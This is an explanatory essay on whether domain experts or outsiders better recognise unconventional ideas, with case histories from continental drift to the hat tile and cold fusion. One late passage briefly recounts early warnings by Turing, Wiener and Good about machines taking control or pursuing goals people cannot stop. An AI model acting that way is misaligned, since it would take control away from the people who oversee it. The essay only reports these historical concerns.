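# Experts and outsiders as judges of unconventional ideas

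## What it means to spot a good idea, and who counts as an outsider

An unconventional idea is one that most specialists in its field reject or ignore when someone first proposes it. Most such ideas are wrong, but a few, such as continental drift and the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, turn out to be very valuable. Grant panels, editors and investors cannot support every idea, so someone has to choose. Psychologists, economists, sociologists of science and investors have asked whether domain experts or outsiders are better at recognizing the valuable ideas early. Domain experts, or insiders, have long training or a working record in the field to which the idea belongs, and outsiders have neither.

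Recognizing the worth of someone else's idea is different from coming up with it. Popular accounts of who can spot a good idea rely on stories about inventors, which mostly show who came up with the idea.

### Producing, recognising and backing

"Spotting a good idea" covers three tasks. Someone produces the idea, someone, usually another person, recognises its value before it is proven, and someone backs it with money or ten years of a career. Management researchers sometimes divide the process further. Perry-Smith and Mannucci split it into generation, elaboration, championing and implementation, and propose that the idea's creator chiefly needs cognitive flexibility, support, influence and a shared vision, in that order. Their scheme follows the creator, so the simpler division into three tasks is enough for comparing judges.

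In a study of circus acts, the best judges were insiders assessing other people's work. The study offers some of the most direct evidence that producing good ideas and recognising them are separate skills. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, studied "creative forecasting", the prediction of how new ideas will turn out. In his study, 339 circus professionals each watched 10 videos from a pool of more than 150 acts and predicted how much audiences would like, share and financially support them. Berg compared these predictions with the responses of over 13,000 audience members. As Lee (2016) describes the results, creators overestimated their own acts but judged other people's more accurately than managers did, largely because managers undervalued the novel ones. Most of the managers had once been creators, so ignorance of the craft is an unlikely explanation. *Who's the Better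 Judge of a Good Idea*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that creators also beat laypeople and that managers did no better than the general public.

In a follow-up laboratory experiment, Berg randomly assigned some participants to invent product ideas and others to write criteria for evaluating them, then asked everyone to rank four products that consumers had already rated. The inventors more often put the best product first. But that product was also highly novel, so participants who simply liked novelty would have done well on the test without being more discerning. The standard of success also differs by field, since a theory in chemistry does not succeed by pleasing an audience, as an act does.

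Outsiders can produce good ideas that insiders then recognise. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, analysed 166 research problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website offering cash prizes for solutions. Up to 80,000 people could see the problems, 14,659 downloaded at least one full statement, and 993 submitted entries. The firms declared 49 problems solved and paid 59 winners. Solvers were more likely to win the further their expertise was from the problem's field.

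This result favours outsiders as producers of solutions, since the firms' own staff had already failed to solve most of the problems. Scientists in the laboratories that had posted the problems picked the winners. They did not know who had sent each submission, and they used criteria that they had helped to write beforehand. So insiders recognised the outsiders' solutions, at least when they had said in advance what a solution would look like. The study could not detect any good submissions that they rejected.

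People can also back an idea without recognising it as a good one. Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who became a venture capitalist, describes a case on the Khosla Ventures podcast *Instigators of Change*. In 2010 Patrick Brown, a Stanford professor, brought him a plan to replace animal farming. Brown had no company, product or sample. Khosla's first reaction was that the plan was ridiculous, but he invested $3 million because the market was enormous and the aim seemed to him too important not to try, whatever the odds. The plan became the company Impossible Foods. Khosla did not need to believe that Brown would probably succeed. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby explains on the same podcast that if nine long shots in ten go to zero, the tenth has to return more than ten times the original stake for the investor to profit overall.

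### Kinds of outsider

"Outsider" can refer to four kinds of people. Some are specialists from another field, such as the physicist John Hopfield, who took up neuroscience in his forties. Some are newcomers, who are learning the field but have little record in it. Others are generalists with no particular field, and the most relevant here are superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Others are amateurs, such as the draper Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, who was the first person to see bacteria.

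These people differ in what they lack and what they bring. Hopfield brought mathematical tools that neuroscientists did not have. A newcomer has roughly the same tools as everyone else in the field but has less invested in them. A superforecaster may know nothing about neurons and still have a good sense of how often bold claims turn out to be true.

Writers on the subject often group different kinds of outsider together. *The genius of the amateur*, by Alvin Djajadikerta and a co-author in Works in Progress, is the fullest recent case for outsiders, and it counts anyone who comes from another discipline, works outside established institutions or is early in a career. On that definition Einstein was an outsider in 1905 because he worked in a patent office, although he had a degree and was writing about physics. So was Peter Mitchell, who left a post at Edinburgh University and worked out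 how cells make energy in a private laboratory in a manor house. If the test is training and working record, Mitchell was an insider. Any tally of breakthroughs by outsiders will depend a good deal on how it classifies people like these.

Jeppesen and Lakhani distinguish more carefully between technical marginality, which means having one's expertise in another field, and social marginality, which means being distant from the establishment of one's own profession. They used gender as a proxy for social marginality, reasoning that women in science have often been kept out of its inner circle, and found that female solvers did significantly better than men. But a woman chemist who solves a chemistry problem is socially marginal and technically an insider, so her success is no evidence that chemists should defer to physicists or to people outside science.

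Results for one kind of outsider do not carry over to another. InnoCentive let anyone register, but it recruited through science journals, academic conferences and scientific societies, so its solvers mostly had some scientific training. The finding about distance is therefore weak evidence about amateurs. Khosla generalized further in a 2014 article. He cited a University of California study in which 284 experts made 28,000 predictions and did only slightly better than chance and worse than basic algorithms, then praised naive entrepreneurs who just try things. But the experts were politicians, professors, correspondents and consultants, and founding a company is a different task from forecasting. Khosla also compared the experts only with chance and algorithms, not with founders.

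Judges also differ in expertise. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans classified how people assess other people's expertise (summarized in Reagle, 2009, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*). Peer review is "downward discrimination", in which the reviewer knows at least as much as the author. "Technical connoisseurship" is skill in judging work that one can't do oneself, as when an architect who has never laid a tile recommends one. It depends on what Collins calls interactional expertise, roughly the ability to speak a field's language without being able to do its work. According to Physics World, Collins thinks this is common in science because managers and peer reviewers must often make decisions in areas where they have no training. Several members of a panel of eminent scientists may therefore be close to outsiders on any one proposal. Downward discrimination presumably works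 less well when an idea is so new that nobody yet knows more about it than its author.

### Recognition as a detection problem

Recognising good ideas is like reading X-rays for tumours, in that the judge looks at many cases, few of them positive, and says yes or no to each. The base rate, b, is the share of ideas that turn out to be valuable. The hit rate, h, is the share of valuable ideas that the judge endorses, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of worthless ideas that the judge endorses.

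Of all ideas in the pool, a fraction bh are valuable and get a yes, and a fraction (1 − b)f are worthless and get a yes. So the chance that an endorsed idea is valuable is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 ideas with a base rate of 1%, 10 are good and 990 are bad. A generous judge might have a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, while a strict judge might have rates of 40% and 1%.

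| | Generous judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas endorsed (of 10) | 6 | 4 |
| Bad ideas endorsed (of 990) | about 50 | about 10 |
| Chance that an endorsed idea is good | 11% | 29% |
| Gain per good idea needed to break even | about 8 | about 2.5 |

The last row assumes that each bad bet costs 1. The generous judge finds two more good ideas than the strict one but also backs about 40 more bad ones, so the generous judge comes out ahead only if a good idea brings in more than about 20. The strict judge is therefore the better choice in a business where a success returns five times the stake, but the generous one is better where a success returns a hundred times the stake, despite being wrong about nine times in ten.

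Which judge is more useful also depends on the budget. The comparison was for a funder who can afford to back all of the roughly 56 ideas the generous judge likes. A funder with money for only 14 would get 4 good ideas by backing the strict judge's whole list, but one or two by picking 14 at random from the generous judge's list. A small funder should therefore prefer the strict judge, however large the payoff from a good idea.

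The two judges also differ little in discernment. Signal detection theory measures discernment with d-prime, which is how far apart good and bad cases look to the judge, in standard deviations. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the generous judge scores about 1.9 and the strict judge about 2.1, so they differ mainly in where they set the bar. Likewise, "outsiders are more open to new ideas" might mean only that outsiders set the bar lower. To show that one group is better at recognizing good ideas, a study has to count the bad ideas the group endorsed as well as the good ones. Stories about vindicated geniuses can't show this because they leave out the bad ideas.

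In *Learning to Learn* (2003), the mathematician Richard Hamming warns his students that a researcher can ignore the crackpots outside the field and miss the next big idea, or listen to them and waste all his time. He adds that an expert who says something can be done is probably right, but he advises finding another expert if the first says it can't.

Whether Hamming's rule holds depends on the base rate of good ideas. In the example above, the strict judge rejects 986 ideas, and only 6 of those are good, so this judge's "no" is right more than 99% of the time and the "yes" only 29%, which is the reverse of Hamming's rule. If the base rate rises to 50%, the same judge's "yes" is right about 98% of the time and the "no" only 62%. Hamming's advice suits an engineer asking about a project that serious people already think might work, but it would be a poor policy for unsolicited mail.

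### The main positions

Djajadikerta and the co-author argue that outsiders see things insiders cannot. They describe science as alternating between building models of the world and refining them. In their view, insiders are good at refining models but grow attached to their theories. Outsiders notice anomalies that specialists have learned to overlook, bring in tools from elsewhere and can work for longer without following fashion. They also fault insiders as judges, arguing that senior specialists control funding, publication and hiring, and favour work that fits what they already believe.

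The evidence in the Works in Progress essay is mainly about who produces good ideas, rather than who recognizes them. In one count of roughly 200 winners of major prizes in computing and neuroscience, 18 had citations that explicitly connect artificial intelligence with brain science, and 14 of those 18 were at least partly interdisciplinary by training. People who win prizes for joining two fields might be expected to have trained in more than one. The charge of gatekeeping does concern recognition, but it claims that insiders miss good ideas, which leaves open whether outsiders in the same positions would choose better or just accept more ideas. The essay also acknowledges that a productive system needs both kinds of work.

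Khosla goes further. On Khosla Ventures' podcast he says that, with perhaps one or two exceptions, no large innovation he has seen in some forty years came from experts in the area, whereas almost all incremental innovation does. His examples of large innovations are Airbnb, Tesla, Amazon and SpaceX. He was milder in a 2019 lecture at MIT, saying that "most" large innovations have "generally" not come from experts, according to MIT News' *Entrepreneur Vinod Khosla*. In the same lecture he celebrated his investment in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was set up to commercialise fusion technology developed by MIT researchers, who are about as expert in the field as anyone. Khosla seems to distrust long service in an incumbent industry rather than expertise in general.

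Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, looks first at who is proposing an idea. In *Crazy New Ideas*, Graham (2021) concedes that most implausible ideas are bad and can be safely dismissed, except when a reasonable domain expert proposes them. Such a person knows how odd the idea sounds and proposes it anyway, which suggests that they know something the listener doesn't. Graham also thinks that everyone, experts included, is too much in the grip of current assumptions. Experts therefore filter their own strange ideas too harshly, and the ones they share have already passed a strict test. He believes that someone who bet on all such ideas would end up ahead, though he doesn't count how many have succeeded or failed.

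In the terms used above, Graham is saying that the proposer's record changes the base rate. If 10% of reasonable experts' odd ideas turn out to be good, instead of 1%, the gain from a good idea has to be only about 1.8 times the loss from a bad one, rather than 20 times, for the generous judge to do better than the strict one. This is advice about whom to listen to, and a complete outsider could follow it.

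Graham's essay and the one in Works in Progress also agree more than their titles suggest. Graham says in a note that the expertise may lie in another field and that such crossovers tend to be particularly promising, so his principle covers Hopfield. The two essays disagree about people with no deep expertise in any relevant field. In another note, Graham limits the principle, more or less, to mathematics, engineering and the hard sciences. He thinks crazy-sounding ideas in politics are generally as bad as they sound.

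The remaining position is that the answer depends on the field and the task. In one version, it also depends on how far the outsider is from the problem. Roblog's *Insiders and outsiders*, a blog essay, weighs the freedom of not knowing the conventional approach against the disadvantage of not knowing what has already failed. It favours the "adjacent outsider", who knows something of the domain without belonging to it. Its main evidence is a 2013 study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make protective gear more comfortable. Each group had more and better ideas for the other groups than for its own. All of them wore such gear, so none was naive about the problem, and the task was again producing ideas rather than judging them.

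Fields also differ in how soon and how clearly judges find out they were wrong, and psychologists count quick, clear feedback among the conditions for trusting expert intuition. When one InnoCentive client wanted an enzyme stabiliser that works at high pH, its chemists could test the solutions submitted. A panel weighing a new theory of how continents move has no such test and may wait decades to learn whether it chose well.

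## Famous cases of dismissed ideas and who first recognised them

Geologists took more than fifty years to agree that continents move. Popular accounts of such cases usually describe one outsider opposing a closed profession. They tend to leave out the experts who supported the outsider early and the good reasons other experts had for doubt.

### Outsiders who were right

Alfred Wegener was a German meteorologist, known for a textbook on the atmosphere, when he presented continental drift to a meeting of geologists in January 1912. He had been reading geology seriously for about four months. His timing was good because the old theory had just failed, as the historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*. Nineteenth-century geologists had thought that the Earth wrinkled like a drying apple as it cooled and shrank. But the folding they mapped in the Alps required an impossible amount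 of shrinkage, and physicists had found that radioactive rocks produce heat. Gravity measurements also showed that continents float on denser material, so they could not sink to become ocean floor. Similar fossils had been found on continents now far apart, and Wegener reasoned that if no land between them had sunk, the continents must have moved.

Many geologists rejected continental drift, Americans most angrily. Oreskes gives three reasons for the American reaction. American geologists valued weighing several hypotheses against each other, and thought Wegener had picked his theory first and collected the evidence afterwards. They had made very accurate gravity predictions with a model of the crust that drift seemed to contradict. They also interpreted ancient rocks by comparison with the present world, which seemed unreliable if the continents had moved. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey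 Willis offered another explanation for the fossils, proposing that narrow land bridges like the Isthmus of Panama had risen, let animals across and sunk again. Nobody had any evidence for the bridges apart from the fossils they were supposed to explain, but the proposal largely ended the American debate.

The best-known objection to Wegener's theory is that he could not say what moved the continents. Oreskes denies that this was the real reason geologists rejected it. They debated several mechanisms at the time, and one of them, Arthur Holmes's proposal that hot rock circulates slowly beneath the crust, is close to the modern view. The physicist James Trefil gives the objection more weight, and adds that some of Wegener's other claims were false, such as that the continents would rise higher on average over time. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of contemporary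 comments, includes Wegener's concession that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared". He also dated the split between Greenland and Europe so recently that the two would have to be separating by about two metres a year, roughly a hundred times the actual rate.

A geologist in the 1920s could reasonably doubt the proposed mechanism and speed of continental drift, but those doubts were a poor reason to dismiss the evidence from fossils and matching rocks. The eminent geophysicist Harold Jeffreys went much too far when he wrote, in a remark quoted by Inside Science, that drift "explains nothing we wish to explain".

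Wegener's status as an outsider probably made the attacks nastier. But the American geologist Frank Taylor had published a similar theory in 1910, and most of his colleagues ignored it, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*. Wegener's fellow meteorologists didn't rally to him either. The English meteorologist C. E. P. Brooks, who wrote about past climates, saw nothing of value in continental drift, although Wegener's strongest evidence came from climate.

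Wegener's most useful early supporters were geologists, including Holmes in Britain, Reginald Daly, a professor at Harvard, and Alexander du Toit in South Africa. Daly helped du Toit get the money to survey South America in 1923 and check Wegener's claim that its rocks matched Africa's. Du Toit found that they did. The evidence that converted the rest of the profession came from geophysics. In the 1950s British physicists studying magnetism in rocks found that the continents had moved relative to the magnetic poles. By 1966 researchers had used surveys paid for by the US Navy to confirm a prediction that the sea floor would carry parallel stripes of alternating magnetism. According to Trefil, the profession changed its mind in less than five years once such data began to arrive.

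John Harrison, who built the first clock accurate enough to find longitude at sea, got expert support much sooner. He was a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude to within half a degree. A clock that kept the time of the home port would solve the problem, since every hour's difference from local time corresponds to 15 degrees. Isaac Newton accepted the principle but warned that no watch yet made could cope with a ship's motion and with changes of heat and damp. Most astronomers preferred to work from the position of the Moon. Whether Harrison counts as an outsider depends on whether the problem belonged to astronomy, in which he was an amateur, or to clockmaking, in which he was among the best in the country by 1730.

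Around that year Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, received Harrison and sent him to George Graham, London's leading maker of clocks and instruments, who lent him money. The Royal Society gave Harrison its highest medal in 1749. His long struggle over payment came afterwards. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch, was off by about five seconds on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, and it passed a second trial in 1764. The Board of Longitude, which controlled the prize, paid half and then asked for proof that other craftsmen could make copies. Harrison had grounds for suspicion, because Nevil Maskelyne, a champion of the lunar method, had just joined the Board as Astronomer Royal. But the Board also had good reason to ask, since a navy needs hundreds of watches and the first copy took another watchmaker about two years. Harrison got most of the rest of the money from Parliament in 1773, when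 he was 80.

David Smith, a retired print technician in the north of England, liked to play with shapes on a computer and cut them out of card. In November 2022 he noticed that a 13-sided shape, now called the hat, seemed to cover the table without forming a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had wanted a single tile that behaves this way, an "aperiodic monotile", since the 1970s. Most doubted that one existed, and many had given up hope, as Scientific American reports. Smith emailed a drawing to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, whom he knew from a mailing list for tiling enthusiasts, programmers and mathematicians, according to the university's *Trick of the hat*. A proof was published about four months after Smith's first sketches.

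Kaplan could tell almost at once that the shape, called the hat, was special. He had written software that surrounds a tile with rings of copies until no further ring will fit. Kaplan (2025) explains in *The Path to Aperiodic Monotiles* that no shape that fails to cover the plane had ever got past six rings. The program completed 16 rings of hats before he stopped it, so the hat either covered the plane or had beaten the record by ten. Kaplan and Smith brought in two more researchers. One of them, Joseph Myers, a software engineer with a doctorate in combinatorics, proved in just over a week that the tiling can never repeat. The four announced the result on 20 March 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Hobbyist Finds Math’s Elusive ‘Einstein’ Tile* (2023).

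The proof grouped hats into four kinds of cluster and showed that the clusters must combine into larger versions of themselves, and so on without end. A repeating pattern cannot have that structure. The argument needed a computer to check many cases, so Smith, Myers and colleagues (2023) used two separately written programs and added a second proof of a new kind in *An aperiodic monotile*. Some people objected that the tiling uses mirror images of the hat, which they counted as a second tile. Smith soon noticed that a related shape led to a tile that needs no mirror images.

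Smith found a kind of shape that experts had failed to find. Myers had searched trillions of shapes built from squares, hexagons and triangles without finding one. Marjorie Senechal, who studies tilings, suggested to Quanta Magazine that mathematicians had looked too much at shapes with unusual symmetries, while hobbyists are "not burdened with knowing how hard this is". Other amateurs had made discoveries about tilings too, including Marjorie Rice, a housewife who found a new family of pentagonal tilings in 1975. Nobody dismissed the hat, though, and the first expert who saw it had the tools to test it and found that it passed.

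### Insiders remembered as outsiders

Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues famously refused to wash their hands, was a medical insider. He had qualified as a physician in Vienna and in 1846 became first assistant in obstetrics at the city's general hospital, a post like that of a chief resident, according to *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis*. Medical students attended births in the first of the hospital's two maternity clinics and midwives in the second, and about three times as many mothers died in the first. Semmelweis concluded that students and doctors were carrying matter from corpses to the women, and in May 1847 he made them wash their hands in chlorine solution. Deaths in the first clinic fell from about 18% of mothers in April to about 2% in June.

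Historians and philosophers disagree about why Semmelweis failed to convince more people. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) describes a study that attributes his failure to accepted ways of thinking and finds no weakness in the evidence. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2022), the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki disputes the usual picture of him as an excellent reasoner. If she is right, the slow acceptance of his views is less puzzling.

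The two positions are easier to reconcile if handwashing is separated from Semmelweis's theory. The case for washing was strong, and it grew stronger after he left Vienna in 1850. Staff at the first clinic became half-hearted about chlorine, and the death rate there climbed to a peak of 9.1% in 1854, according to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*. The theory was much weaker. Semmelweis came to believe that decaying organic matter caused every case of childbed fever, but he could not show what in that matter did the harm, and he waited more than ten years to publish a full account. Doctors could fairly doubt the theory, but refusing to try the washing, which cost almost nothing, is harder to excuse.

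Some doctors did see the importance of Semmelweis's work. The dermatologist Ferdinand Hebra published the first report of the results in 1847, and Josef Skoda, who headed the hospital's department for chest diseases, lectured on them to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in 1849. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* recounts that Skoda had himself been ridiculed when he developed methods of diagnosing lungs by sound, with a professor joking that he had never heard a pneumonia play the fiddle. Abroad, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a journal notice from January 1852, called Semmelweis's evidence "overwhelming", but took it to show that doctors carried the disease from one patient to another, which was not quite Semmelweis's claim. Bacteriologists settled the matter only around 1880, after Semmelweis's death in 1865, by identifying the microbes responsible.

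Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who showed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, also belonged to the profession they challenged. Warren was a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia. In 1979 he noticed spiral bacteria in stomach samples and made them clearly visible with a silver stain he had previously used to look for syphilis. Marshall was training in internal medicine there, and in 1981 the head of gastroenterology suggested that he look into Warren's bacteria. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) says he had "the right interests and skills" to follow up the discovery. In *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005), Marshall instead credits his inexperience, saying that if the dogma is wrong "it's better to know nothing about it".

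Their 1982 study of 100 patients found the bacteria in everyone with a duodenal ulcer and in 80% of those with a gastric ulcer. Australia's society of gastroenterologists turned the work down for its annual conference. The editor of *The Lancet* wanted to publish the full paper but struggled to find reviewers who agreed that it was important. He published it anyway in June 1984.

Microbiologists were much more receptive, as the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997) shows in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*. After Marshall spoke at a 1983 workshop in Brussels on related bacteria, several of them looked for the organism in their own patients and found it, and their interest made gastroenterologists take the idea more seriously. Thagard thinks gastroenterologists were less receptive because they already had a theory of ulcers, which blamed acid. They also had good evidence for it. Drugs that neutralised or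 suppressed acid healed over 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, plausibility and Greek tragedy*, although the ulcers tended to return when treatment stopped.

Thagard also says that the evidence for the bacterial theory was still "meager" in the mid-1980s. Finding bacteria in ulcer patients does not show that the bacteria came first. When Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984, his stomach became inflamed, but he did not develop an ulcer. Better evidence came from a trial he and his colleagues ran from 1985 to 1987, in which ulcers healed in 92% of patients who had lost the bacteria and 61% of those who still had them. Other groups got similar results. In February 1994, the US National Institutes of Health assembled fourteen experts who had not taken sides, and they concluded that infected ulcer patients should receive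 antibiotics. This was eleven years after the first publication, a long delay for patients but not an absurd one, since the profession had to wait for the trials.

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, decided in 1958 that ulcers were an infection. He treated them with a mixture of antibiotics, by his own account in 30,000 people. An American medical journal rejected his paper, and a disciplinary committee fined him. He could not show anyone the bacterium, and he kept no proper record of how his patients fared. In 1967 he asked the Greek health minister for a trial with 50 patients on his treatment and 50 on the usual one, but officials refused. Experts were right to doubt him on the evidence he had shown them, but refusing the trial was much harder to justify.

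Physicists received two of Einstein's 1905 ideas very differently. He was a patent examiner at the time, but he had published five papers in Germany's leading physics journal and nearly finished a doctoral thesis. Max Planck, who advised that journal on theory, began lecturing on special relativity within months and published work on it in 1906. Einstein's proposal that light comes in discrete packets met much more resistance, because physicists had a century of evidence that light is a wave. Even Planck, whose work had inspired the idea, doubted it. When he and three colleagues recommended Einstein for the Prussian Academy in 1913, they asked its members not to hold the proposal against him. Robert Millikan confirmed Einstein's equation for the photoelectric effect by 1916 but still rejected the theory behind it. Most physicists accepted light packets only after Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments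 of 1923. Einstein had the same job when he published both ideas, so his position cannot explain why one gained Planck's support within months and the other took eighteen years to persuade most physicists.

### A letter from Madras, and two fields that waited

Srinivasa Ramanujan was a self-taught clerk in Madras when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in January 1913, enclosing pages of formulas without proofs. Two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, had reportedly returned earlier letters without comment. Hardy at first suspected a hoax, but then spent an evening on the formulas with his colleague J. E. Littlewood. Some were already known, some he could prove with effort, and a few he could not prove. He decided that those must be true because, if they were not, "no one would have had the imagination to invent them".

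Hardy could make that judgement because infinite series and integrals were his own subject. He also had to tolerate errors, since several of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were wrong. Members of the young Indian Mathematical Society had recognised Ramanujan earlier, having read his notebooks by about 1910. They were less able than Hardy to judge how good he was, but they published his work, and one of them, R. Ramachandra Rao, paid him an allowance when he had no money.

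Neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells, went out of favour twice. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single trainable layer cannot do some simple tasks, such as telling whether an odd number of inputs is on. Nobody then had a good way of training several layers, and most researchers in artificial intelligence moved on. John Hopfield's model of memory revived interest in 1982, and in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed how to train several layers by tracing each error back through the network. During the 1990s other methods did as well or better on the small datasets available, and many specialists lost interest again.

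Hinton is better described as an insider with an unfashionable view, though the essay in Works in Progress presents him as a psychologist who moved into computing. His first degree was in psychology, but his doctorate, from 1978, was in artificial intelligence, and by 2012 he had been a professor of computer science for decades. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had backed him with a small programme from 2004, when few others would. In 2012 he and two students entered a contest in recognising photographs and got about 15% wrong, against 26% for the next best team. Many researchers in computer vision had thought little of neural networks, but the field switched to them within a few years.

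Research on the risks of advanced AI began with prominent mathematicians, then passed to outsiders and later back to insiders. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose slightly different from the one we want and that we cannot stop in time. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer ones. All three knew early computers well, but they were not clearly insiders or outsiders because the field did not yet exist. In *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences*, Dietrich and Harman (2006) use the phrase "outsiders before the inside" for such people in early biology, including the monk Gregor Mendel.

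For decades most AI researchers ignored warnings that advanced AI could be dangerous. Their programs could barely recognise a cat, and there was no dangerous system to study. As late as 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Meanwhile, outsiders did much of the work of developing the subject, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, took up the problem in the mid-2010s, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. Many leading specialists now take the risk seriously, but their concern doesn't show how large the risk is, and no experiment has settled the question the way trials settled the cause of ulcers.

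### Dismissed ideas that were wrong

The psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky resembled the outsiders who were later vindicated, except that his theory was wrong. He argued in *Worlds in Collision* (1950) that Jupiter had thrown out Venus as a comet, and that its passes near the Earth around 1500 BC caused the plagues and miracles in the Bible. Astronomers replied that the energies were impossible and that Venus could not have settled into its nearly circular orbit so quickly. Some also behaved badly. Harlow Shapley of Harvard pressured the publisher, Macmillan, which gave up the bestseller because it feared for its textbook sales.

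Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus would be hot and that Jupiter would give off radio noise. In 1962 a physicist and an astronomer wrote to the journal *Science* asking that he get credit for these predictions, although they rejected his theory. But Venus is hot because its thick atmosphere traps heat, and a theory that makes many loose predictions will get some right. Carl Sagan, one of Velikovsky's critics, recalled a professor of Semitic studies who thought the ancient history in the book was nonsense but was impressed by the astronomy. Sagan had the opposite reaction, so each man rejected the part he was qualified to judge.

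In March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two respected electrochemists, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their evidence was excess heat, which chemists know how to measure. Physicists pointed out that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill everyone in the room. Chemists received the pair warmly at a meeting of thousands in April, and the state of Utah put up about $5 million.

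Laboratories around the world tried Fleischmann and Pons's cold fusion experiment within weeks. Some reported heat, then withdrew their claims. At a physics meeting in May, a Caltech team reported finding neither fusion products nor excess heat, and Nathan Lewis, the chemist who led its experiments, criticised how Fleischmann and Pons had measured the heat. Britain's Harwell laboratory, which Fleischmann advised, also found nothing. By November a US government panel had recommended against any special programme. The profession that had welcomed the claim also did much to refute it, and specialists tested the idea fairly and quickly before dismissing it.

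Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told the public in 1970 that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds. In 1976 he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 patients with terminal cancer who took it had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients who had not. Doctors objected that Cameron had chosen the comparison group from old hospital records, so the two groups might have differed from the start. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, published in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. Pauling fairly objected that most patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy, but the second enrolled patients who had not. He was partly right about colds, since later trials found that regular vitamin C shortens them by about 8% in adults, though it does not prevent them in most people.

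Pauling and the two electrochemists fit poorly with Graham's advice to listen to reasonable experts with odd ideas, since all three were such experts when they made their claims. However, Graham says only that such bets pay off on average, and testing these claims did not cost very much. Pauling was no more reliable as a judge in his own field. He was one of the world's authorities on crystals, yet he spent his last years denying that quasicrystals, ordered solids whose pattern never repeats, existed. Dan Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize for discovering them.

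### Who recognised the ideas

| Idea | Who proposed it | Early support from | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanujan's formulas, 1913 | Amateur | Mathematicians in India, then Hardy | Proofs, for most | Days for Hardy to be convinced |
| Hat tile, 2022 | Amateur | Computer scientist who studies tilings | Proof | 4 months |
| Cold fusion, 1989 (wrong) | Specialists from another field | Some chemists | Failed replications | 8 months |
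| Vitamin C for cancer, 1976 (wrong) | Specialist from another field, with a surgeon | Few cancer doctors | Randomised trials | 9 years |
| Bacteria and ulcers, 1983 | Insiders | Microbiologists | Antibiotic trials | 11 years |
| Light packets, 1905 | Insider | Very few physicists | X-ray experiments | 18 years |
| Neural networks, revived 1982 | Physicist, psychologists, computer scientists | Small group across those fields | Photograph contest | 30 years |
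| Handwashing, 1847 | Insider | Doctors in other specialties | Bacteriology | Over 30 years |
| Marine chronometer, about 1730 | Self-taught clockmaker | Astronomer and clockmaker | Sea trials | 34 years |
| Continental drift, 1912 | Specialist from another field | Minority of geologists | Sea-floor magnetism | 54 years |

Outsiders proposed several of the good ideas in the table, but experts were prominent among the early supporters of every one. Often those experts worked in fields close to that of the specialists who objected, like the microbiologists who accepted Marshall's bacteria. Experts in a nearby field know enough to check the evidence and have not built their careers on the belief it threatens. Research on AI risk is the clearest exception, since outsiders kept it going for years before many specialists joined them. It is not in the table because the question is still unsettled.

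Specialists in neighbouring fields can also be too generous. The chemists who applauded cold fusion were outsiders to nuclear physics, but close ones, much as the microbiologists were to gastroenterology. Such specialists may simply apply a lower standard, and a handful of famous cases is too few to tell whether they do.

How long experts took to accept an idea depended more on how easily someone could test it than on who proposed it. The two ideas they accepted fastest came from amateurs, both in mathematics, where a proof needs no new instruments. Wegener's supporters had to wait for ships to map the magnetism of the sea floor. In Harrison's case, building a good enough clock took about thirty of the 34 years. But the tests that Semmelweis and Lykoudis wanted needed no new technology, only a basin of chlorine solution or a hundred patients, and the delay was the fault of the experts who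 would not try them.

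## Why famous cases mislead about outsiders and experts

A list of famous breakthroughs can contain more outsiders than insiders even when each insider is much more likely to succeed. Suppose 10,000 outsiders and 500 insiders work on hard problems, and each outsider has a 0.1% chance of a breakthrough while each insider has a 1% chance. The outsiders would make about 10 breakthroughs and the insiders about 5.

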